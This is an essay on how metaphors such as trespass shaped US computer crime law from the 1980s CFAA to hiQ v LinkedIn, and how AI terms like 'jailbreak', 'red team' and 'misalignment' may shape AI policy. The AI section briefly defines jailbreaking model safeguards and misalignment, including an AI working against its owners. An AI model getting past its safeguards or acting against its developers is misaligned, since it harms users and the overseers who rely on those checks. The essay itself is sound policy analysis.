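# Security metaphors in computer policy and the vocabulary of AI risk

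## How a word can shape a policy

Computer security borrows most of its vocabulary, including "break-in", "virus", "key" and "attack", from older subjects such as burglary, medicine and war. Lawmakers and officials adopted the same vocabulary when they began to regulate computers. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), works like a law of trespass. US export rules once treated encryption software as a munition, and the US military came to describe the internet as a "domain" of conflict, like land or sea.

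People who write rules for artificial intelligence have since adopted more terms, among them "jailbreak", "red team", "uplift" and "misalignment". These also have practical consequences. In June 2026, for example, an order took a commercial AI model offline over a reported jailbreak. It is less clear how much the words influence such decisions. Calling something a break-in may lead an official partway to a decision about how to respond. Or officials may decide for other reasons, such as fear, money or a rival state, and choose a vivid word afterwards. Both things happen, and telling them apart takes a few ideas from the study of metaphor.

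### What a metaphor carries over

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, so assumptions about the second carry over to the first. Calling a website a house, for example, brings different assumptions from calling it a shop.

*Norms of Computer Trespass*, by the law professor Orin Kerr (2016), explains why the answer matters. People know not to enter a stranger's house uninvited, even if the front door is unlocked. If a flower shop's door is unlocked on a weekday afternoon, anyone may walk in and look around, but they may not enter the back room marked for employees or stay after the owner tells them to leave. New York's trespass statute does not spell out these rules. It forbids entering premises "unlawfully", which it defines as entering when one is not "licensed or privileged" to do so, and shared habits determine when that applies.

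Websites are too new to have habits as settled as these, so lawyers borrow them from buildings. Kerr's example is the case of a man named Auernheimer, one of two men who used a program to collect over 100,000 email addresses from an AT&T website. The company had left the information at web addresses that it assumed outsiders would not guess. On appeal against Auernheimer's conviction for unauthorized access, the prosecutors compared the website to a residence, where a stranger trespasses even if the front door stands open. The defence compared it to a public space. Each comparison came with its own verdict. The appeals court chose neither: it reversed the conviction in 2014 because the government had prosecuted in the wrong district. (Kerr represented Auernheimer, and acknowledges it in the essay.)

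Both metaphors also leave things out. When someone visits a website, their browser sends a request and the owner's computer sends back a copy of a page, so nobody enters anything. People who argue from the house metaphor also apply the strict rule against trespass without its mild penalty. Simple trespass in New York carries at most fifteen days in jail, while violating a computer trespass law can often mean several years in prison.

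### Generative metaphor

Some metaphors shape both what people take a problem to be and which solutions seem natural to them. Donald Schön, a scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called these "generative metaphors" in a 1979 chapter, *Generative metaphor*, which he later republished (Schön, 1993). He sided with those who see metaphor as part of how we think, including how we "set the problems we later try to solve", rather than with the many linguists and philosophers who had treated it as an oddity of language to be explained away.

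One of Schön's examples comes from product design. Engineers were trying to make a paintbrush with synthetic bristles, but it kept leaving uneven strokes. One of them remarked that a paintbrush is a kind of pump. The team had been thinking only about the bristles, but now they looked at the spaces between them, through which the paint flows, and improved the design.

Schön's policy example is slum housing, which the Union of International Associations retells in *Generative metaphor and policy-making*. Planners who see a slum as a blight or a disease think of surgery and clear it. Planners who see the same slum as a natural community think about how to improve residents' lives there. Schön says we can recognize a generative metaphor by the feeling that it is obvious what is wrong and what needs fixing. He also says that appeals to fact cannot end such a dispute, because each side has already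 picked the facts it considers relevant. That seems too strong for law, where judges sometimes look at how a system works and drop a comparison that does not fit. Critics of the phrase "cyber war" have since applied Schön's idea to diplomacy, arguing that the phrase steers governments towards blaming attackers and away from fixing insecure systems.

The phrase "AI race" may also shape policy. Philip Boucher (2021), in *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?*, a briefing for the European Parliament, points out that a race has one finish line and one winner. A government that accepts the word will therefore ask whether it is ahead or behind, even though AI is a range of technologies that countries use for different purposes. Boucher suggests speaking of an "AI Olympics" instead. His argument is sound, but he gives no example of a government that spent or regulated differently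 because of the word, and countries do compete.

### Where metaphors enter technology policy

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law, gathered many such claims in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI. He lists 55 things people have compared AI to, from "stochastic parrot" to "the new electricity", and identifies five stages at which a comparison can affect what happens to a technology.

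A word's influence can begin while a technology is still being developed. After General Motors suddenly cancelled its EV1 electric car, describing such a car as a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers and investors interested. Language had the opposite effect in the Soviet Union, where campaigners in the early 1950s denounced cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience and philosophers rejected the comparison of man and machine. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

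In the second stage, scholars study a technology's effects. The comparison between software code and legal text, for instance, encouraged legal scholars to study code. In the third stage, campaigners compete for political attention. Campaigns against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained support by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach worked less well against "killer robots".

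Officials then choose their policy tools. Those who think of an AI system as a product will turn to product safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights that do not look like consumer injuries. Legislators and judges act last. Plaintiffs suing the makers of AI image generators called the systems "collage tools" that store compressed copies of the pictures used in training. Others replied that a model is closer to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. The companies have copied the pictures if a court accepts the first comparison, but they may not have broken copyright law if it accepts the second.

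The examples vary in strength. Many rest on one scholar's reading of events, and Maas often introduces them with "it has been argued". Electric cars would have had other advantages whatever they were called. He also cites an experiment in which a change of metaphor shifted people's views on crime but did not overturn the majority. The court cases are stronger examples because the outcome can depend directly on which category a judge puts something in. Maas calls a term that works this way a legal "sorter".

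### From description to power

A policy word usually gets its force in three steps. Someone uses it to describe a thing. Lawmakers or officials then write it, or a similar word, into a definition. That definition determines when officials can use a power, such as bringing charges, requiring a licence or ordering a recall. Anyone can dispute the description before it becomes a definition, but afterwards the people affected mostly have to argue about whether the definition covers them. That argument is narrower, and losing it can have serious consequences.

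The first step usually involves little deliberation, because borrowing is easy. The codebook of *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, has one category for participants who reason by analogy with other technologies or institutions and another for the reuse of existing definitions and templates to save work. *Mind The Gap* (2026) adds that regulators say AI systems "reason" and "decide" because they have no other vocabulary at hand and because the companies selling the systems already talk that way.

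The term "high risk" in European law is a clear example of a word shaping policy. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms occur within fifteen words of one another in official AI texts from the European Union, the United States and China. In the EU texts, "high risk" was the best-connected term, with direct links to about 37% of the others. Guo and Zhang call it a "legal trigger". Once a system counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, its maker must meet documentation and assessment requirements before selling it.

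The same vocabulary had different associations in the other two countries. "Safety" was closest to "robustness" and "reliability" in the American texts. The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability". So three governments can all endorse "AI safety" while one means a certified product, another a dependable system and the third an orderly society. The method only measures how officials write, which may differ from what they enforce, and the American texts include a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

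A policy can go wrong by leaving a key word undefined. The CFAA never defines "without authorization", and an appeals court held in 1991 that a trial judge did not need to explain "authorization" to the jury, because the word was in common use. Kerr reports a survey in which Matthew Kugler asked 593 American adults how far various computer users had authorization for what they did, on a scale from one (not at all) to six. An employee who sold the employer's trade secrets scored 1.43, and one who checked the weather at work for personal reasons scored 2.32, also near the bottom. These ratings had little connection with what the respondents thought should be a crime, so a jury that applies the word without a definition could convict people whom few would want to punish.

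A more careful definition can still depend on the metaphor. Boucher notes that the European Commission's 2018 phrase, "systems that display intelligent behaviour", was too vague for a statute. The 2021 draft of the AI Act therefore listed techniques instead: machine learning, expert systems and statistics. But it grouped such different tools in one law only because people already called them all AI.

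Definitions also become outdated. Maas uses "governance misspecification" for cases in which a defined term drifts away from the law's purpose. US export controls of the 1990s set thresholds for "high-performance computers" that did not allow for further improvement in computers. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could place them in space without technically putting them into orbit.

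### Sorting the AI terms

The four main terms in AI policy have different origins and can mislead in different ways. Not all of them are metaphors, and they won't necessarily repeat the history of "trespass."

"Jailbreak" is a metaphor that passed from prisons to the practice of getting around the restrictions on a device and then, as *RICoTA* (2025) recounts, to chatbots. In AI, it means prompting a model to produce what its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from helping with harmful requests) are meant to block. A jailbreak is universal if it works across many kinds of request and narrow if it works for one or a few. The metaphor suggests that something dangerous was behind a single wall and is now outside it. This fits a narrow jailbreak poorly, because the model stays where it was and still refuses most of what it refused before.

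*STAR* (2024) traces the term "red team" to Cold War military simulations in which red teams attacked and blue teams defended. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, defines red teaming in AI as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities and other threats. The term is mostly literal in AI too, because people do play the adversary. The risk is that a company uses the name without the rigour and counts a few afternoons of awkward prompts as a red-team exercise.

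"Uplift" measures how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools already available. Suppose 30 out of 100 volunteers complete a task with textbooks and a search engine, and 45 out of another 100 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. This figure can be wrong if, for example, the researchers chose a weak baseline or volunteers unlike the people who worry the government. Someone also has to decide how much uplift is too much, which no experiment can settle.

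"Misalignment" took its present sense within AI research, where it means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers or users did not want. The word draws on an old mechanical image, wheels out of line, but it did not bring a body of law with it, as "unauthorized access" brought the law of trespass. Its weakness is that it covers both a program that takes a forbidden shortcut and one that works against its owners, so a reader who hears it without details may assume the worse of the two.

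If words influence policy mainly by bringing in old legal assumptions, the effect should be strongest for "jailbreak" and very weak for "uplift". With "uplift" and "misalignment", problems are more likely to come from how people measure or define them.

### Four questions for each case

A vivid word near a decision proves very little. Four questions help to establish whether it made a difference.

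1. Does the word appear in the record of the decision? The record means the statute, ruling or order itself and the papers that the decision-makers had before them. A word that journalists added later cannot have moved anyone. Even a place in the record is not enough, as Auernheimer's case shows: the comparison with a house was in the government's brief, and the judges decided on other grounds.
2. Did the word settle who was covered? One can put a plain synonym in its place and see whether the rule still reaches the same people. "High risk" in the EU's AI Act clearly does sort people, because some firms have to certify their systems and others do not. "Race" places no one under any duty.
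3. What rival cause explains the outcome? Maas credits the word "cyberspace", and the military's idea of it as a domain of conflict, with helping to bring about US Cyber Command. Armed forces that depend on computer networks had reasons to organise their defence whatever they called those networks.
4. What changed when the word was narrowed? If a court or agency reads a term more tightly and different people win, the term was doing some of the work.

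The last question comes closest to an experiment, and *hiQ Labs Inc v LinkedIn Corp* (2022) is a good example. The data company hiQ collected profiles that LinkedIn's members had made public. LinkedIn told hiQ by letter to stop, and argued that any further access would be "without authorization" under the CFAA. The federal appeals court for the western states saw a serious question about whether those words apply to a site that anyone may visit without permission. Mondaq's legal commentary *Ninth Circuit Reaffirms That Data Scraping From Public Websites Does Not Violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* explains the court's reasoning that the comparison with breaking and entering does not fit a public page, which has no gates to lift or lower. The court therefore left in place an order barring LinkedIn from shutting hiQ out.

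The ruling was preliminary, however, and the judges relied on the rule of lenity as well as the comparison of a website to a house. Under that rule, courts read unclear criminal statutes narrowly, which would have favoured hiQ even without the comparison.

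## Hacking as breaking and entering: the first US computer crime laws, 1983–1996

American lawmakers came to think of hacking as burglary partly because of some teenagers and a film. The teenagers, from around Milwaukee, called themselves the 414s after the local area code. In 1983 they used home computers and telephone lines to get into machines at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York and other places. This took little skill, because manufacturers set standard passwords on new machines and printed them in the manuals, and many owners never changed them. The Los Alamos password came from such a manual, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), a report on hearings held after the break-ins.

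Accounts of the harm differ. The Harvard Crimson (1984) described 80 intrusions at the hospital, in which the callers read private patient data and at least twice shut down the system that planned treatment. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), its report on the bill that became the CFAA, added that the callers could have altered the radiation doses of 6,000 past and present patients. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, gave a less alarming account. Its *Computer Crime* (1986) noted that the Los Alamos machine was new and still in testing, and that many such incidents did little damage or would have been stopped by simple safeguards.

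*WarGames* opened on June 3, 1983. In the film a teenager dials into the US air defence computer, takes it for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. The real intruders borrowed from it: they set up their own way back into one of the machines under the name "Joshua", the password in the film. (The Crimson places this at the hospital and the House committee at Los Alamos.)

Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David the day after it opened. According to MEL Magazine's oral history *How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, which quotes Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Reagan recounted the plot to a room of officials and members of Congress on June 8. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey answered a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think".

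### What the hearing heard

In September a subcommittee of the House science committee, chaired by Dan Glickman of Kansas, began three days of hearings on computer security. Members watched a clip from *WarGames*, and the first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s. Representative Bill Nelson of Florida asked Patrick when he had first questioned the ethics of what he was doing, and Patrick answered, "Once the FBI knocked at my door."

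The subcommittee's report remarks that a hacker who would never consider "breaking and entering" into someone's home seems to lose those ethics at a keyboard. Among the witnesses, the head of operational security at Los Alamos called unauthorized access, at best, little different from "a joyride in a stolen car". An FBI official said a computer was an instrument for some traditional crime, much like a gun, a knife or a forger's pen. These comparisons imply different laws. If hacking is burglary, the crime is the entry itself. If the computer is only an instrument, the crime is still theft, and Congress might need no new offense, or only a broader fraud law.

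Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the Rand Corporation, had advised the film's writers and told them that people who worked on supposedly sealed military systems often left a line open so that they could work from home. Yet he told the subcommittee that in business the technical threat was minimal for the time being and that the big threat was "people within the system themselves". The House Committee on Science and Technology adopted that view in its findings. Its recommendations came under nine headings, including training, research and clearance for federal workers who handle sensitive data, and none proposed a new criminal offence. Science committees do not write criminal law, so the omission proves little about Congress as a whole. But the members still worried mostly about management after watching the clip and questioning a real hacker.

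### The directive that gave the job to the NSA

Reagan's question to Vessey led instead to a presidential directive. Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. After fifteen months of memos and working groups, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on September 17, 1984.

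Its vocabulary came from signals intelligence. The drafters described the new machines as "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access and related forms of technical exploitation", and they had foreign intelligence services in mind as well as terrorists and criminals. Latham's draft put the NSA in charge of securing all of these machines, and Kaplan reads it as covering business and personal computers too.

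Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected that the NSA, whose charter limited it to surveillance of foreigners, should have no role in Americans' daily lives. Kaplan credits Brooks with the bill that took the power away from the agency. Congress passed it as the Computer Security Act of 1987, which left the NSA responsible for classified systems and put a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, in charge of standards for most other federal computers. Congress did not oppose better security. In April 1984 Glickman's subcommittee had itself suggested expanding the Defense Department's Computer Security Center, a unit inside the NSA, or creating a similar civilian body.

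The same film contributed to two policies that used different words. A former NSA official treated Reagan's question as a problem of interception and proposed that the NSA handle it. The judiciary committees, which deal with crime, treated the 414s as intruders and drafted a criminal offence. Both groups described the problem in terms of the work they already did, which is a reason to be careful about crediting the film with either policy.

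### Bills older than the film

Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced the first computer crime bill in Congress in 1977, six years before the film that popular accounts credit with producing the law. A year earlier, government auditors had identified 69 computer-related crimes in federal programs, with losses of more than $2 million. Ribicoff's bill stalled largely because members thought it extended federal jurisdiction too far. Nelson, who helped to pass a Florida law in 1978, brought a version of the bill to the House in 1981. The Parallax's *Where did the CFAA come from, and where is it going?* gives the popular account, which goes from Reagan's question to the administration demanding legislation and six antihacking bills later that year. *Attacks on computers*, a 1984 conference paper from Los Alamos, confirms that six House bills on computer crime appeared in the 1983 session.

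The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on Nelson's bill in September 1982, nine months before *WarGames* was released. Roger Olsen of the Justice Department described the computer as a "vehicle" for fraud, as the mail is in mail fraud. He complained that prosecutors had to force new conduct into old offences. In the Seidlitz case, the owner of a computer company had stolen software by tapping into a former employer's system from his own terminal. Only two of his fifty calls crossed a state line, and without them the federal government would have had almost no case. Even so, Olsen said he could not "in all candor" claim that a new law was clearly needed, because nobody had reliable figures on computer crime.

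Olsen also said that the department had helped draft Ribicoff's bill, and that the draft contained a clause on illegal access, damage and destruction. The idea of punishing access therefore existed before the 414s became known.

The politics changed in 1983. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Computer Crime*, a folder of White House papers from 1984, includes a Justice Department memo that credits "media attention" for the considerable support in Congress. The same memo warns that the administration risked being "left behind", which fits poorly with the idea that the White House demanded legislation after seeing a film. The department's bill was still waiting for clearance in April 1984, when John Roberts, a White House lawyer who later became chief justice, reviewed it. Roberts joked that one of its penalties, confiscating the offender's computer, would deter the "junior high school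 computer whizzes" who break into Los Alamos and aim the missiles at New Jersey.

The department's explanation of that bill also relies on the image. The main offence was still fraud, in language taken from the mail fraud statute. A separate misdemeanour covered access alone, whether or not the person took anything of value. The fraud model could not explain the harm of access alone, because nobody had lost money, so the drafters turned to property law. They wrote that such conduct was "akin to a trespass", and that someone who rummages through a computer does the same sort of harm as an intruder who secretly enters a home to read the owner's papers.

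### A trespass law

Representative William Hughes of New Jersey, who chaired the House subcommittee on crime, wrote the bill that passed. The Office of Technology Assessment described two approaches open to the bill's sponsors: a "trespass" law, which punishes unauthorized access to certain information or machines, and a "tool" law, which punishes fraud or theft committed with a computer. Most rival bills took the tool approach, but Hughes chose trespass. The House report on his bill, number 98-894, compared the offence to "breaking and entering" and contrasted it with using a computer to commit a crime as one might use a gun. Courts cited this sentence decades later.

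Caution about federal power does not fully explain the choice. Hughes's bill originally had two more sections that covered private computers across the country, and they came out only in the final negotiations with the Senate. Congress then attached the rest to a spending bill in the last days of the 1984 session. The law made it a felony to obtain classified information through unauthorized access, and a misdemeanour to obtain financial records that way or to meddle with information in a federal computer.

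The trespass approach requires prosecutors to prove that access was unauthorized, which is difficult when the suspect is an employee with a password. Yet the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the hacker issue was "frequently blown out of proportion" and that dishonest or disgruntled staff with authorized access were "a far greater source of risk" than outsiders. It cited a survey of banks and insurers in which clerks committed most of the smaller frauds and middle managers most of the larger ones. Interviews with 46 people who had defrauded federal programs showed that they were typically young, well-regarded insiders who typed in false data so that the system would pay out money.

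The office acknowledged that this evidence was limited. In one survey, 25% of respondents reported losses from computer crime in the past year, while in another only 2% of banks reported any computer fraud. The claim about insiders was based on a few small studies and the opinion of security experts, who nearly all agreed, but nobody had measured the true rate. Still, it was the best information Congress had, and Hughes's law was better suited to outsiders.

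Prosecutors needed the new computer crime laws less than the publicity suggested. Two researchers telephoned 106 officials in states with such laws and found only 32 convictions under them. Some prosecutors preferred ordinary theft and burglary statutes because they carried higher penalties. The Justice Department later told the US Sentencing Commission's Computer Fraud Working Group that federal prosecutors still charged some computer cases as wire fraud.

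### The 1986 Act and its two phrases

Congress rewrote the law in 1986 and named it the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Section 1030(a) now listed six offences, most of which depended on one or both of two phrases: "without authorization", which describes an outsider, and "exceeds authorized access", which describes someone who is allowed to use the computer but goes beyond that permission.

| Offence in the 1986 Act | Whom it reaches | Maximum prison term, first offence |
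|---|---|---|
| (1) Obtaining classified information | Outsiders and insiders | 10 years |
| (2) Obtaining bank or credit records | Outsiders and insiders | 1 year |
| (3) Accessing a federal computer | Outsiders, including staff of other departments | 1 year |
| (4) Fraud by means of a computer | Outsiders and insiders | 5 years |
| (5) Altering or destroying data, or blocking its use | Outsiders | 5 years |
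| (6) Trafficking in passwords | Anyone with intent to defraud | 1 year |

The Act leaves "without authorization" undefined, but it defines "exceeds authorized access" as using a computer with authorization and then using that access to get or change information that the user is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". This definition is circular because the Act does not say what entitles a user to information. Suppose a bank clerk whose password opens every account looks up a neighbour's balance out of curiosity. The clerk's entitlement could depend on the password, which allowed the search, or on the staff handbook, which forbade it. The Senate Judiciary Committee described this and the other new definitions as "self-explanatory".

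The 1984 wording had plainly made the clerk's motive matter, because it covered people who used their access "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend". The committee said it replaced this with "exceeds authorized access" to simplify the language. If it changed nothing else, the purpose test survived, though the new phrase does not mention purpose. The committee dropped the old phrase from the offence about federal computers without replacing it, and Senators Charles Mathias and Patrick Leahy welcomed the removal of "one of the murkier grounds of liability".

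The Office of Technology Assessment had suggested clarifying "authorization" and offered a workable starting point, a proposed amendment to Virginia's law. Under the amendment, a person acts without authority if he has no permission from the owner and no reasonable grounds to believe he has it, or if he exceeds the permission he has. Anyone who reasonably believed that the owner had given authority would have a defence. Connecticut had already enacted nearly the same wording. Congress instead protected honest mistakes by requiring intentional access, so that people who "stumble into" someone else's files would not be criminals.

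Elsewhere in the bill, treating hacking as trespass rather than theft kept punishment down. The committee noticed that anyone who breaks into a computer learns how to get in and uses some of its time, so a law against taking things of value, read literally, would turn every intrusion into a felony theft. It therefore excluded cases in which the intruder gained only the use of the machine, and it insisted on a clear line between computer theft and "simple trespass", a misdemeanour for a first offence.

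The senators also knew that the comparison with a building was imperfect. The new offence of accessing a federal computer exempted employees who looked where they should not within their own department, because the rules inside a department were rarely clear. But it covered a Labor Department employee who got into an FBI computer. Mathias and Leahy accepted this but pointed out that many agencies' databases have "permeable membranes" between them rather than walls.

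### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, then a network of mostly university and government machines. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Morris's worm exploited flaws in a mail program and in a program for looking up other users, used links that let users of one machine into another without a password, and guessed passwords. He meant it to spread quietly and expose poor security. It copied itself far faster than he expected, and computers around the country crashed or stopped responding. The cost of dealing with it at each site ranged from $200 to more than $53,000.

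A jury convicted Morris under the fifth offence in the table, which applied only to access without authorization. On appeal, in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he argued that he was an insider who had at most exceeded his authorized access, since he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley on the same network. The court disagreed because he had found holes in the mail program and the other program and used them to reach other machines, rather than using the programs to send mail or look people up. The worm had also guessed passwords on computers where he had no account.

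The court also held that the trial judge did not have to explain "authorization" to the jury, because the word was "of common usage, without any technical or ambiguous meaning". Yet in the same opinion the court had just worked out its own test for authorization, whether someone uses a program for its intended function, and applied it to Morris. The lack of a definition hardly mattered in his case, because his program guessed strangers' passwords and no ordinary meaning of the word would have helped him. But the ruling allowed trial judges to leave harder cases to a jury's understanding of the word. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

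### All computer trespass

The 1996 amendments widened the Act more than any earlier change. Until then, simply obtaining information was an offence only if it came from a bank, a credit agency or the federal government. The amendments covered any information on a "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, as long as the conduct involved an interstate or foreign communication. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its 1996 report that "obtaining information" includes merely reading it, since a copy leaves the original where it was. Obtaining information of little value was only a misdemeanour unless the offender acted for profit or to further a crime or a civil wrong.

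That report also contains the broadest statement of the burglary idea, that the law "criminalizes all computer trespass, as well as intentional damage by insiders". The committee was describing only the offence of damaging a computer, though later readers can easily take the statement as a description of the whole Act. Under that offence, an employee who damaged a system through carelessness committed no crime, while an outsider who did the same faced up to five years in prison if reckless, and up to one year even if the damage was an accident. The committee reasoned that "the intentional act of trespass" made the outsider's conduct criminal.

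This is the clearest sign in these thirteen years that the image affected the law's content as well as how it was promoted. The offences are defined by access and authorization, without the word "trespass", and some kind of computer crime law was probably coming even without the 414s or the film. But a law that treated the computer as a tool would have focused on what each person did with it, and there would have been less reason to treat two careless people so differently. The Justice Department's own draft included both access and fraud, so the outcome was not inevitable.

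Congress expected the 1996 changes to have little effect. The Congressional Budget Office noted that courts convicted fewer than 50 people a year of federal computer crimes and expected no significant increase. But the definition of a protected computer covered more machines as the internet grew. By 2010, *Cybercrime*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service (Doyle 2010), summarized the private machines it covered as "computers connected to the Internet". Reading a page on almost any of them without authorization could now be a federal crime, and the Act still did not define "authorization".

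## How computer trespass law overreached and was narrowed, 2000–2022

Once the CFAA covered nearly every online computer, whether someone had committed a federal crime often depended on who could refuse permission, and how. An owner can refuse it with a password, a line in a staff handbook, or a clause in terms of use that hardly anyone reads. If a computer is like land, all of these should count, because a landowner may set almost any condition of entry, and a visitor who knowingly ignores it is trespassing.

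*International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006) shows how far judges could take this. A man who had quit his job deleted files from his work laptop for his own benefit, and the federal appeals court in Chicago decided that he had done so without authorization. The court reasoned that he had broken his duty of loyalty by acting against his employer, which ended his authority to act for the company and, with it, his right to use the laptop. He lost that right even though nobody had told him so and nothing about the laptop had changed.

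### When breaking a rule became breaking in

Lori Drew, a Missouri mother, helped create a MySpace profile for a fictional 16-year-old boy, "Josh Evans". "Josh" befriended a 13-year-old neighbour and then turned on her, and the girl killed herself in 2006. Missouri prosecutors found no state law they could charge Drew under. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace had its servers, charged her under the CFAA, on the theory that a false profile broke MySpace's terms and so made her use of its computers unauthorized. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours in 2008. The judge agreed that the Act covered her conduct as written, but he set the conviction aside in 2009 because a law that reached every breach of a website's terms would be unconstitutionally vague. Kerr, who represented Drew, points out that MySpace's co-founder had lied about his age on his own profile.

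Aaron Swartz, who campaigned for free access to information, used the open network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to download millions of academic articles. When MIT blocked his guest account, he made another. Prosecutors charged him in 2011 with offences that carried a maximum of decades in prison. He killed himself in January 2013, before trial, so no court decided whether opening a new guest account after a block amounts to breaking in.

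A jury convicted Auernheimer, who had collected email addresses from AT&T's website, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. He was serving that sentence when the appeals court reversed the conviction because the case had been brought in the wrong district.

*Craigslist v. 3Taps* was a civil suit against a company that copied and republished classified advertisements anyone could read on Craigslist. Craigslist sent 3Taps a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but 3Taps continued through other addresses. In 2013 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss the CFAA claim. He observed that Congress could have protected only "nonpublic" information but had not. The parties settled in 2015.

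David Nosal's case initially went the other way. He left an executive search firm to start a rival, and former colleagues who still worked there sent him confidential information from its database. They had valid passwords, but company policy allowed them to use the database only for the firm's business. Prosecutors charged Nosal with helping them exceed their authorized access. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected those charges. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that, on the government's reading, describing yourself online as "tall, dark and handsome" when you are short and homely could "earn you a handsome orange jumpsuit". But Nosal's group had also used a current employee's password to get into the database after the firm had withdrawn their own access, and in 2016 the same court held that this was access without authorization.

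Other appeals courts split over whether breaking workplace rules could violate the federal computer trespass law. Those in New York and Richmond agreed with the Ninth Circuit that it could not, while those in New Orleans, Chicago and Atlanta held that it could. An employee who broke office rules by looking up a neighbour in a work database out of curiosity could therefore be committing a federal crime in Florida but not in California.

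### Who actually sued whom

These cases are famous because they are strange. The best evidence on ordinary cases is Jonathan Mayer's *Cybercrime Litigation* (2016), a study of CFAA suits and prosecutions filed in federal courts in 2012. Mayer searched legal databases and Justice Department announcements, read about 600 filings and recorded how the parties knew each other and what the defendant had allegedly done.

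| What Mayer found in the 2012 filings | Civil suits (325) | Criminal defendants (133) |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant was an employee, consultant or contractor | 162 (50%) | 64 (48%) |
| Defendant was a stranger or unidentified | 38 (12%) | 44 (33%) |
| Defendant allegedly took or misused information | 170 (52%) | 82 (62%) |
| Defendant got past a technical protection | 99 (30%) | 68 (51%) |

Congress had allowed private parties to sue under the Act since 1994, but few did until about 2002. Over the next ten years, the number of district court opinions in such suits rose more than tenfold. Most of the 2012 suits were business disputes, typically against someone who had left to join a competitor or start their own business. Even defendants who had got past a technical protection had usually done so with a stolen password. Among the criminal cases, 38 defendants faced charges over government computers.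 Of these, 21 were current or former government employees who had misused valid log-ins, and 12 of the 21 worked in law enforcement.

Mayer concludes that most cases looked nothing like hacking. That description is fair, but it does not prove that the law was not working as intended. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned Congress in 1986 that dishonest staff were a greater risk than outsiders. Plaintiffs can also sue only people they can find, so hackers in other countries rarely appear in court filings, however much damage they do. The figures cover a single year, and Mayer, who worked on the Swartz and Auernheimer litigation, describes himself as a critic of the law.

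His figures also temper some of the critics' alarm. Only 5 of the 325 civil suits involved automated interaction with a website, as in the 3Taps case. Most convicted defendants received no prison sentence, which suggests that prosecutors often showed restraint, but also that many of the offences were minor. However, the average sentence among all defendants whose cases had closed was four to five times as long as in the 1990s.

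### Was trespass the wrong idea?

The law professor Dan Hunter argued that the metaphor of "cyberspace as place", which people use when they talk of visiting a website, had led judges to treat websites as parcels of land, with bad results for the public. He thought the metaphor was too deeply rooted to remove. Mark Lemley (2002), in *Place and Cyberspace*, agreed about the damage but thought judges could still notice where the comparison fails. Nobody really enters a website, and a website can serve far more people at once than a shop can hold. Copying information also leaves the original with its owner, whereas occupying land keeps the owner off it.

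Some of the plainest examples came from a related area of law, trespass to chattels, which lets people sue someone who interferes with their movable property, normally only if the interference causes harm. In 2000 a federal judge used this law to stop Bidder's Edge, a site that compared online auctions, from sending automated programs to eBay. Lemley argues that courts in such cases claimed to apply the rule for movable goods but in fact applied the one for land, under which entry alone is enough. In 2003 California's Supreme Court required harm when it ruled for a former Intel employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of the company's staff.

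Libertarians in the 1990s had called cyberspace a separate place to argue that governments had no authority over it. Lemley also found it ironic that, within a decade, companies were using the same idea to bring in real property law. The metaphor alone therefore seems unlikely to have decided anything. *Common Law Property Metaphors on the Internet* (Balganesh, 2006) suggests instead that courts wanted to regulate how people behaved online and used property law because it was convenient. If so, judges used the idea of place to justify a choice they had made on other grounds.

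Kerr defends trespass as the right frame. He argues that because shared ideas about when entry is welcome are still unsettled online, judges should choose sensible ones. He compares putting up a website to selling at a public fair, where the seller agrees to let everyone look. In his view, access becomes unauthorized only when the owner requires authentication, a check that the user is the person entitled to the information, and someone gets in who is neither that person nor acting on their behalf.

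Under this test, it is trespass to use a stolen password or to use an account after the owner has cancelled it. Hard-to-guess addresses, blocks on particular internet addresses and terms of use are only "speed bumps". Kerr gives the example of a public site whose terms exclude left-handed people who enjoy opera. A left-handed opera lover who reads the site has broken a rule but hardly deserves arrest. The test replaced Kerr's earlier proposal, which depended on whether someone had circumvented a restriction written in code. He came to think that proposal was too vague. The new test would also have cleared Drew and Auernheimer, both of whom he represented. It is weakest for free accounts, because a site that gives a password to anyone who asks has not really checked users' identities. Some scholars would not count such a password as a barrier.

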